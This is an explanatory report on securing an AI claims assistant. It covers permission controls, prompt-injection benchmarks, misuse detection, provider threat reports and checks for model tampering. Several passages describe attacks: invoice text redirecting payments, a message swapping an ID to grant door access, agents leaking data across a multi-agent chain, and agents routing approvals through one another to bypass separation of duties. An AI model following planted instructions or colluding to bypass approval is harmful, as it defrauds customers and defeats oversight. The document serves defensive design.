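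The policy would block the payment to the plumber because the assistant had read an untrusted invoice before drafting it. But it would also block the £400 payment to the policyholder for the same reason. The insurer could label invoices as trusted, but that would remove the protection. It could instead have SEAgent ask for a person's approval, but someone would then have to approve nearly every payment. Ji and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks that used Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, although anyone can edit it.

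SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, whereas Progent refuses it. A new tool therefore works immediately under SEAgent, but an operator who forgets to write a policy may not notice.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a system published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the task between two language models. The planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. For the burst-pipe claim, the program might do the following:

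1. Fetch the claim, the policy and the invoice.
2. Ask the second model whether the policy covers the damage, and for how much.
3. If it does, draft a payment of that amount to the account in the customer database.

CaMeL's second model reads the documents but cannot call tools. A hidden instruction in an invoice can change the model's answers, but it cannot add a payment to the program, which already exists. CaMeL also records which sources contributed to each value, so a policy can require the account number to come from the customer database. This is more precise than SEAgent's path rule, which treats amounts and account numbers from an invoice the same way.

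That extra policy matters because an agent can follow a correct plan but use a false value. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent to give a homeowner's daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in the message substituted another ID, so the agent gave the attacker access.

### Separate proposing and approving components

Jing applies separation of duties to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a gate approves or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so persuasive text has no effect on it.

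Each approval covers the exact file the executor will run and works only once. After Jing added a check of the file's contents just before execution, the system stopped 90% of attempts to misuse or alter an approved action, up from 61%. The insurer can do the same by including a hash of the payment draft in the clerk's approval, so that nobody can change £400 to £4,000 between approval and release.

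Using a second agent as the approver is a much weaker safeguard. Jing cites a warning that agents can bypass separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. If both agents run the same model, the same sentence in an invoice may also mislead both.

### Test results and later checks

The most common test is AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the data. Its original version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapt to the defence. In the table, attack success is the share of attacks that achieved their aim.

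| Control | Test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, gpt-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change; up to 7 points lost in Ma and colleagues' tests |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench, ten scenarios, gpt-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
| MiniScope | About 2,600 artificial requests for ten real apps | Not measured | Not measured | 1% to 6% slower |
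| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% | On 214 tasks from another test, correctness fell from 73% to 68% in one set-up |
| CaMeL in each agent | AgentDojo extended to several agents, five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | Largest loss of ten defences on four of five models in Ma and colleagues' tests |
| Separate roles | 313 cases, 117 of them used to measure attack success | 98.3% | 7.7% | Refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks |

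The rows are not a ranking. Jing's cases start after the model has proposed a dangerous action, so almost all of them succeed without a control. Much of the improvement came from the operating system's sandbox, which limits the files a program can change. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of the attacks succeeded.

A control that refused every call would also score 0%, so SEAgent's score alone does not show that an agent can still do useful work. Ji and colleagues measured useful work on different tasks from the attacks, so the result does not show how much of AgentDojo an agent can still complete under SEAgent's policies. On tasks that needed two tools, performance fell from 74% to 50%, a larger drop than the average in the table.

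Progent's 1.0% attack success rate came from a demanding set-up in which the system automatically approved every proposed expansion of its policy. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text could lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The approval step in Progent's current design addresses this, as long as someone reads the requests.

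Ma and colleagues' results support Progent's security more than its claim that it barely reduces the useful work agents do. On GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. They warn that a low attack success rate may reflect a resistant model rather than an effective defence. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Members of the team helped build three of the ten defences (ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard), but not Progent or CaMeL.

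CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in these tests, but how much it limits an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the kind of task. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026) notes that agents in general scored lower partly because they often stopped to ask for confirmation, which a real user could have given. But CaMeL has to plan before it reads, so it suits a routine claim far better than a request to "deal with whatever this customer wants".

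Such vague requests are also the most vulnerable to attack. When GPT-4o-mini had no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 43% to 64% for more specific requests. The insurer could replace the assistant's open text box with a form on which the handler selects the claim and the action.

### Delegated authority and several agents

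When the assistant works for a handler, it should have only the permissions that the handler and the assistant both hold and the task requires. If the handler may not open a neighbour's injury claim, the assistant may not open it for them, even if it may open it for someone else. The payment system and the claims database can enforce this if each request's credential names both the handler and the assistant.

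Restrictions can disappear when one system passes authority to another. Suppose the insurer's policy permits a payment of £400 to the policyholder, but the harness issues a token containing only the permission "may draft payments". The payment system can verify the token correctly and still accept a payment to the plumber. Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure with email, where permission to send one summary to one person becomes permission to send mail. Either the token has to specify the claim, account and amount, or the harness has to enforce them before it sends the request.

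Limits can also fail when agents share a task. If the assistant gives two sub-agents a £5,000 limit each, they can draft payments totalling £10,000 without either exceeding its limit. Zhou and Zhang propose reserving part of a shared limit before each action, in a single step that two agents cannot perform at once. If a payment request times out, the reservation should stay in place until the payment system confirms whether it created the draft.

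Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately is not enough. They asked three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The request passed to the messaging agent included an instruction that had been hidden in the applicant database, so that agent's planning model treated the instruction as coming from the user. The agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

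Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving planner reads only the instructions. In their larger test, it reduced attack success from 0.2% to 0.0%. The agents also completed somewhat less useful work, though the loss was smaller with stronger models. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a complementary limit for coding agents. Its system sets a ceiling on authority before any agent reads outside text, and sub-agents can receive only permissions below that ceiling.

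### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

Rule 1 stops the claims assistant from changing bank details. Suppose the insurer also has a customer-service agent that may change these details but cannot draft payments. An attacker could persuade that agent to replace the policyholder's account number, and the claims assistant would then pay the new account because it is labelled "verified", without either agent breaking its rules.

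*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking at design time whether permissions spread over several agents add up to a dangerous combination. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes explicit bans on dangerous combinations, along with a ceiling on each role's permissions. SEAgent can enforce a ban within one task. For example, one of its policies blocks an agent from sending email after it has read sensitive personal data. However, SEAgent clears its graph after each round and restores only the history selected as relevant, so it could miss a change of bank details that another agent made days earlier. The payment system could catch that case by holding any payment to an account whose details changed in the past week until a person has phoned the customer.

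### Who writes the policy and who approves exceptions

Hand-written policies contain mistakes, and a model that writes policies can make mistakes or be misled. The insurer can have its security and claims staff write fixed rules that no model can change, such as rule 1 and the £5,000 limit, and have a model add stricter rules for each claim. Progent supports this because its fixed rules take priority over the generated ones.

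*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting the data that tools return as well as the calls an agent can make. An assistant checking a burst-pipe claim doesn't need the customer's medical history, so the claims database should leave those fields out of the records it returns.

Approval requests can become too frequent to be useful. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope prompted for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. If 18% of the insurer's 200,000 daily calls needed confirmation, each account would receive 12 prompts a day. If each took ten seconds, staff would spend 100 hours a day answering them, and many would soon click "always allow".

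In AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, because updates that narrowed a policy took effect automatically. The insurer could reduce that share further by refusing routine expansions and asking people to approve only the release of payments. The approval screen should show the claim, the account and the amount, because a clerk can't check a payment if the screen only says "Allow the assistant to continue?"

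### Agents that use a screen

Some agents operate software by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. Their tool call may be only "click at 640, 412", and the coordinates don't show whether the button there closes a window or releases a £4,000 payment, so a rule can't use them to separate the two. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not cover such agents. They suggest limiting clicks to certain regions of the screen, but the effect of clicking in a region changes whenever the page does.

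Other systems enforce limits where it is clearer what an action does. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's requests to websites and maps actions such as a purchase to those requests, and VeriSafe Agent, which compares changes on the screen with a specification of what should happen. Both depend on an accurate description of each application. The insurer has a simpler option because it owns the payment system, which can apply rule 3 to every draft, whether the assistant called a tool or clicked a button. For websites the insurer does not own, it can give the assistant a read-only account.

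### Restricting abilities inside the model

A 2026 proposal for least-privilege language models would limit the computation inside the model, whereas the controls described so far limit what the model's output can do. One component assesses each request, another decides how much of the model's ability the request needs, and a third restricts the model to that level by lowering the rank of its weight matrices. Rank is roughly the number of independent patterns a matrix can use. The operator can reverse the restriction for the next request without retraining the model.

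This might let the insurer switch off abilities that claims work never needs, such as writing software exploits. It cannot replace rule 3, because drafting a £400 payment to the policyholder takes the same ability as drafting a £4,000 payment to the plumber. The approach needs access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model would depend on its supplier to apply it. If the first component misjudges a request, the model will have too much or too little ability for the task.

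## Finding misuse in the records

A permission check can refuse a payment to the wrong account, but it can't distinguish a claims handler who opens a neighbour's claim for work from one who opens it out of curiosity. The difference shows only across many records, and the insurer adds 200,000 a day. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 900 full-time staff, so programs have to choose the few that a person will see.

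### From a record to a response

The cheapest programs apply fixed rules, which cover only the misuse that somebody anticipated. A rule might raise an alert when one account logs in from two countries within an hour, or when anybody opens a decoy claim, which is a file on an invented customer. Decoys cause very few false alarms because no handler has a reason to read them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends similar tripwires against attacks by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

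A classifier, a model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text, can score every exchange. It can also block an answer if it runs before the answer reaches the screen. But some misuse leaves no sign in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible within an exchange.

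The insurer should therefore add up each account's alerts over a day, a week and a month, so that several weak signs count together. It should also look for links between accounts, because ten accounts that share a device or an unusual prompt template may belong to one person. A program can then combine their scores. Weak links cause errors, because everyone in an office may share one internet address, and linking by address alone would group hundreds of unrelated accounts.

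An investigator then reads the conversations behind the highest scores and decides whether to close the case, restrict or suspend the account, or report the misuse. A program can safely take mild steps by itself, such as asking the user to log in again. Suspension stops a handler from working, so a person should normally decide on it. Some reports have deadlines. For example, if a handler has read a neighbour's injury claim without authority, the GDPR generally requires the insurer to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

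A quick suspension also warns the culprit. Anthropic tries to trace accounts on reseller networks to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This lets it remove a whole network at once, but the misuse may continue while investigators work.

### Twenty bad calls among 200,000

Suppose 20 of a day's 200,000 calls are misuse. The insurer's classifier detects 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls (its false positive rate). It flags 19 of the misuse calls and about 2,000 of the 199,980 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged calls are misuse, even though the classifier judges 99% of all calls correctly. Checking the flagged calls at two minutes each would take 67 hours a day.

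A perfect detection rate would catch only one more bad call. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before half the alerts were real. A second, slower classifier that rereads only the flagged calls can get closer to this. If it keeps 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, investigators have 18 real alerts and 100 false ones to check, which takes about four hours. The gain depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes.

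Counting alerts by account helps even more. Suppose two accounts made the 20 bad calls, ten each, and each gets nine or ten alerts. An average account makes 67 calls a day and gets 0.67 false alerts. If errors are independent, the chance that an honest account gets exactly *k* false alerts is close to e^(−0.67) × 0.67^*k* / *k*!. The chance of five or more is about 0.0006, which is roughly two of the 2,998 honest accounts. Investigators who check every account with at least five alerts in a day would therefore check about four accounts, including both bad ones.

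The calculation uses the average number of calls for every account. A handler who makes 500 calls a day would trigger five false alerts on average and cross the threshold on more than half of days, so the threshold has to rise with the number of calls.

### Clustered errors and patient misuse

Errors aren't independent in practice, because a classifier tends to repeat the same mistake on similar text. Suppose 30 handlers investigate arson, and the classifier flags 10% of their calls because they contain questions about how fires start. These handlers produce only about 200 of the day's 2,000 false alerts, so the overall false positive rate can stay at 1%. But each averages 6.7 false alerts a day, and about 24 of the 30 cross the threshold. Investigators would have to check about 25 honest users' accounts every day instead of two, and most would be the same accounts each day.

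Comparing each handler with colleagues who do the same work is safer than exempting the arson team, which would let any dishonest member act unchecked. An arson investigator with 20 alerts would still stand out against an average of 6.7.

Slow misuse stays under a daily threshold. A handler who makes one improper lookup a day averages about 1.6 alerts a day, far below the threshold of five. Over 30 days, an average honest account collects about 20 false alerts, while the misused account collects about 48. In this case, a monthly threshold of 38 would almost always catch the misused account and would wrongly flag about one honest account, again assuming independent errors.

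If a handler made one improper lookup a week, even the monthly count would not identify the account. It would average 24 alerts, and about 640 honest handlers' accounts would have at least as many by chance. The insurer would need different evidence, such as a program that matches the names and addresses in claims against those of the handler's neighbours and relatives, which also raises privacy problems.

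Misuse can also spread across accounts. If 20 accounts make one bad call each, hardly any of them will reach five alerts. Together they have about 32 alerts, compared with 13 for 20 ordinary accounts. The difference is easy to notice once the accounts are grouped, but it is hard to work out which 20 belong together.

### How reported cases came to light

AI companies' threat reports are the main public evidence of how this works in practice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as the sources of its leads. Its September 2026 report covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine were influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic found seven of these through its own detection or investigations and the other two through outside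 tips. The table includes the two cases that came from outside tips and a selection of other cases.

| Case | What brought it to light | What Anthropic reports about its length |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project | Daily production; no start date |
| Batches of political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after a ban | Several sessions; no dates |
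| About 70 false news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic's investigations | Sites registered in mid-2025; near-identical articles on 11 September 2025 |
| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | Anthropic's investigations | 29 accounts and at least 1,500 headlines; no dates |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Anthropic's investigations | Work began in mid-May 2026 |
| Grant application to make a virus spread more easily | A classifier blocked the request in May 2026 | Operator regained access within days of the ban |
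| Hacking of European political groups | Not stated | A month on stolen keys, in spring 2026 |

Anthropic doesn't say how most of the hacking cases were first detected, and the reports rarely include start dates for any kind of case. So nobody can calculate from them how long misuse usually lasts before a provider notices it.

Anthropic itself found seven of the nine discovered influence operations. This share is not a detection rate, because it leaves out operations that nobody noticed, and their number is unknown. The cases also aren't a random sample, since Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

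Counts of bans have the same gap. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. The number would rise if misuse became more common or if detection improved, so a count of bans cannot support the claim Anthropic (2025) made in August 2025 that its protections were "generally effective".

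The cases show how people get past checks that look at one exchange at a time. One Iranian user made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. When the user split the work into small web-development tasks across several sessions, the safeguards worked less consistently. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find ways around European trade controls, and Anthropic says each request for a quote or a supplier's name seemed mundane.

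Harmless activity is just as hard to separate from misuse when searching by institution. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A provider's records also show only what users tell the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose workers had ChatGPT write daily reports on their victims. One user asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The workers' entries suggested that the scam had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

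When someone spreads work across several AI providers, each provider's records show only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that more of the people OpenAI banned were using several models. The February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

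### Copying a model through many accounts

A company can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Secretly distilling a competitor's model takes a very large number of exchanges. The provider can see these exchanges, but the copier can divide them among thousands of accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The September report describes much larger campaigns.

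| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
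| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 per account. A volume limit could catch accounts that busy. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. An ordinary claims handler makes more than ten times as many calls a day, so a limit that allowed for that work would miss these accounts at their average rate.

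Anthropic found such campaigns by linking accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic had identical patterns and coordinated timing. The prompts could look innocent. A typical one asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might want. The request looked suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

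Anthropic identified the companies partly through request metadata, the details recorded about a request other than its text. Some of this metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Reseller networks make such links less reliable. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that accounts on the same network had the same owner would have blamed the wrong company for some of the traffic.

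These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names and has argued for restricting chip exports to China. It says industry partners who saw the same activity on their own systems confirmed some of the February findings. Outsiders can't check the rest without the account records.

### Stolen and resold access

Calls made with a stolen key appear under the owner's name, but new network addresses, activity at odd hours or a sudden change of subject may reveal the theft. If a key previously used only to process insurance claims were used to write software exploits, even a crude classifier should detect the change.

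Thieves can still go unnoticed for some time. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The person who hacked European political groups for a month wrote a program that rotated requests among several stolen keys, so the extra traffic on each key blended in with its owner's normal use.

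The owner can detect this more easily than the provider because it knows which calls its own programs made. If the insurer rented its model, it could compare its gateway's log with the provider's bill every day. If the gateway logged 200,000 calls and the provider billed for 203,000, the extra 3,000 would have come from somewhere else. This check needs no classifier and works however carefully the thief imitates the insurer's prompts, as long as the insurer knows every route its own programs use.

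Resale creates a different problem because one account may represent many people. Anthropic found a reseller's account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. An alert threshold for that account would mix a dangerous customer's alerts with everyone else's calls. The platform behind the blocked grant application served dozens of researchers and sent their requests through a service with zero data retention, so no text remained to investigate. Even after Anthropic's bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

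On 24 November 2026 the NCSC warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The warning accompanied the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which advises organisations on defending against such frameworks. The security company Infrawatch has found the frameworks running on 8,105 internet hosts, according to Infosecurity Magazine, although legitimate security testers use them too.

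When an attacker uses a model through a reseller, the traffic still passes through the original provider, which has some chance of detecting it. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no records with any AI company, so only the victim's logs can reveal the attack. The NCSC therefore advises thorough logging, along with rate limits for each account, token and login session.

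### Clio and its successors

Investigators can look for patterns across conversations without reading the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out identifying details.
2. A program turns the notes into lists of numbers and groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
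3. A language model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few users, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

An analyst at the insurer would see "questions about burst-pipe claims" with a count, and could move up to broader groups or down to narrower ones. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right topic 94% of the time.

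Clio can reveal misuse that nobody wrote a rule for. It exposed a set of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also exposed clustered classifier errors, the kind that defeat an account threshold. Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their own CVs and players asking about Dungeons & Dragons combat, and had missed some harmful content in translation requests.

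The fourth step limits what Clio can find. If the insurer discarded every group with fewer than 25 accounts, two handlers looking up their neighbours would not appear in the results. To act on any group, investigators have to trace it back to accounts, which removes much of the privacy protection. The insurer should restrict the ability to trace groups as tightly as access to transcripts.

Later systems address other weaknesses. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, published in 2025, summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see what an account has done over a long series of agent actions. That year, Anthropic used it with Clio and classifiers to investigate a business that ran political influence campaigns for several clients. Urania, which Google researchers also published in 2025, adds carefully measured random noise so that the published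 groups hardly depend on any one conversation. Clio offers no such mathematical guarantee, and someone who submitted enough similar conversations might push a target's conversation into a group large enough to survive the fourth step. Noise strong enough to prevent this also hides small groups, so Urania is even less suited than Clio to catching a single handler.

### Planting known misuse

The insurer can measure its detection rate by planting misuse, because the testers know where it is. Random sampling wouldn't work, because it would almost never pick out the one missed bad call among about 198,000 unflagged ones.

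Suppose a small team plants 100 cases over three months, using test accounts and invented claims so that no customer's data is at risk. The investigators don't know which cases are planted. Before the test, the team gives a hash of the complete list to the outside witness, so nobody can quietly drop embarrassing cases later.

If investigators find 80 of the 100 planted cases, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. If they also confirm 40 real cases in the same three months, the true number is about 40 / 0.8 = 50, so they probably missed about ten. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 80% gives a range of 6 to 16 missed cases. A smaller test provides much weaker evidence. If investigators found all of 20 planted cases, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 86%.

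The estimate depends on the planted cases being as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose investigators found 48 of the 50 fast planted cases but only 32 of the 50 slow ones. If the real cases were all slow, the detection rate would be 64%, and about 22 would have gone unnoticed instead of ten. The insurer should therefore report the results for each kind of misuse separately. It should also have people write some of the planted cases, because a language model's examples may resemble the ones that trained the classifier.

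The team can also trace each missed case to the step that failed. The classifier may have raised no alert, the account's score may have stayed below the threshold, or an investigator may have closed the case by mistake. A better classifier would fix only the first of these.

Tips from outsiders are a rougher check, but they don't depend on the testers' imagination. If a provider receives ten confirmed tips in a year and its own systems had already flagged six of the accounts, its detection rate for such cases is about 60%. With so few tips, anything from 31% to 83% is plausible. Outsiders mostly notice operations that publish something, so the rate would be a poor guide to how well the provider detects misuse that involves no publishing. Anthropic's September report describes two influence operations in which the tip came before Anthropic's own detection. It doesn't give the number of tips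 about operations Anthropic had already found, which the calculation also requires.

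## Finding out whether the model has been stolen or changed

A log of who sent which requests reveals little about the model that answered them. If an intruder replaced the insurer's claims model overnight, the next day's log might look normal apart from some unusually large payments. The insurer needs to answer four questions about the model, and each requires different evidence.

| Question | Main evidence | What can still escape |
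|---|---|---|
| Did the server load the approved file? | A signature checked at loading | An intruder who controls the server and skips the check |
| Did that model produce this answer? | Recomputation from the log | Changes small enough to pass as rounding |
| Have the weights leaked? | Outbound traffic; recomputed answers | A very slow leak |
| Was the approved model already compromised? | Training records; tests before approval | A well-hidden backdoor |

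### Signed model files

A large model's weights are usually split across several files, and its settings and vocabulary are stored in others. To sign the model, the release program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the server verifies the signature, hashes the files again and does not start if anything differs from the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. At a gigabyte a second per processor core, hashing a one-terabyte model takes 17 minutes on one core or about a minute on 16.

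The manifest has to cover everything that affects the model's answers, including any small add-on weights that adapt it to claims work. The server also needs a list of current versions, because a signature on version 4.1 stays valid after the insurer withdraws that version. The server should hash each file as it loads it, since an intruder could swap a file between a check and a later read. Files in some older formats can run code as soon as they are opened, so the server must verify the signature before opening them.

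In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the approved hashes in a Merkle tree. Other systems would save the hashes they encounter and periodically check that the tree still contains them. An intruder who wanted to add a false model or remove a real one would then have to break into many systems.

A load-time check depends on the server that performs it. An intruder with full control of that server could skip the check, write the approved hash into every call record and run a different model. Hardware attestation makes this harder, and the insurer can also test the model's answers directly.

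### Why a rerun can give a different answer

If the insurer reruns the burst-pipe request to check that the logged answer is genuine, the new answer may differ even without tampering. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010.

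*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the same model and prompt can give different outputs depending on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together and changes with the load. A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel, and a tiny difference in the results can change which word is chosen when two are nearly tied. Every later word depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although its settings allowed no randomness.

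Most assistants add randomness on purpose. For each token (a word or part of one), the server adds a different random number to the model's score for every possible token, then outputs the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the log includes the seed, a verifier can repeat the random part exactly, and only the rounding differs. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens then matched. The insurer's sample record has no seed, so the insurer should add one, along with the sampling settings.

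### Recomputing answers from the log

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, measures how far each logged token is from the one the verifier would have chosen. The verifier puts the prompt and the logged answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which processes tokens three to five times faster than generating them one by one. At each position it computes a total for every possible token *i*:

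totalᵢ = scoreᵢ + *T* × noiseᵢ

Here noiseᵢ is the random number from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how much the randomness affects the choice of token. The gap is the highest total minus the logged token's total, so it is zero if the logged token has the highest total. If the verifier's choice, "covers", has a total of 12.41 and the logged token, "includes", has 12.40, rounding probably explains the difference. A gap of 3 suggests a different model, setting or seed.

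One gap is weak evidence, so the verifier averages many and compares the result with averages from honest runs. At a 1% false positive rate, Token-DiFR needed 300 tokens to identify almost perfectly the models whose weights had been cut to 4 bits each. Operators do this to save money, usually with some loss of quality. Detecting a milder compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The insurer's answers average about 1,000 tokens, so one to five of them would be enough. Mixed hardware makes the test less sensitive. When the honest runs came from several types of chip, the average gap was not enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models.

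Two other methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes the values and their positions as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for all the activations for those tokens. Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, uses a shared random matrix to reduce thousands of activations to a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between its own numbers and the logged ones.

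| Method | Stored per output token | Added to the insurer's log per day | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Nothing; one seed per call | About 2 megabytes | Detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | About 0.3 bytes on matching chips; up to 7 bytes or more on different ones | About 60 megabytes on matching chips | Detects 4-bit weights within 2 tokens |
| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes | 1.6 gigabytes | No errors when telling apart models, prompts and 16-bit from 32-bit precision |

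TOPLOC accepts an answer if at most 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, and if the remaining digits differ only slightly. Ong and colleagues chose these limits after analysing the errors in the same tests, so the error rate on new data may not be zero. Still, the margin in those tests was wide, as honest runs differed in at most 28 values and runs with a secretly altered prompt differed in at least 67. Small changes are harder to detect, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC, with its fixed limits, fails to detect some kinds of weight compression.

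Recording TOPLOC's data took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. A cryptographic proof would give a stronger guarantee, but Ong's team estimates that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model of that size.

Activations show that the text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. An intruder could write a false answer, run it through the real model and log the resulting activations. Token-DiFR would expose an invented answer because most of its tokens would differ from those the model would sample with the same seed. It could still miss a small edit. In one model that Rinberg and colleagues tested, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score. A 1,000-token answer would contain one of these on average, so a verifier might dismiss a change from £400 to £4,000 as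 noise. The insurer can find that change more easily by comparing the model server's copy of the answer with the gateway's.

Exact recomputation would remove the need for such tolerances. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reran models on Nvidia chips and got results that matched to the last bit. This required the same weights, chip type, software versions, batch size, and division of work between chips. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the log needs little extra data. Results did not match for some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also reproduced a small model's calculations on ordinary processors, so a verifier may not need the same chips as the operator.

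An operator can instead use software whose results do not depend on the batch size, but this reduces throughput. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20%, whereas *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for an early version and about 34% for a later one.

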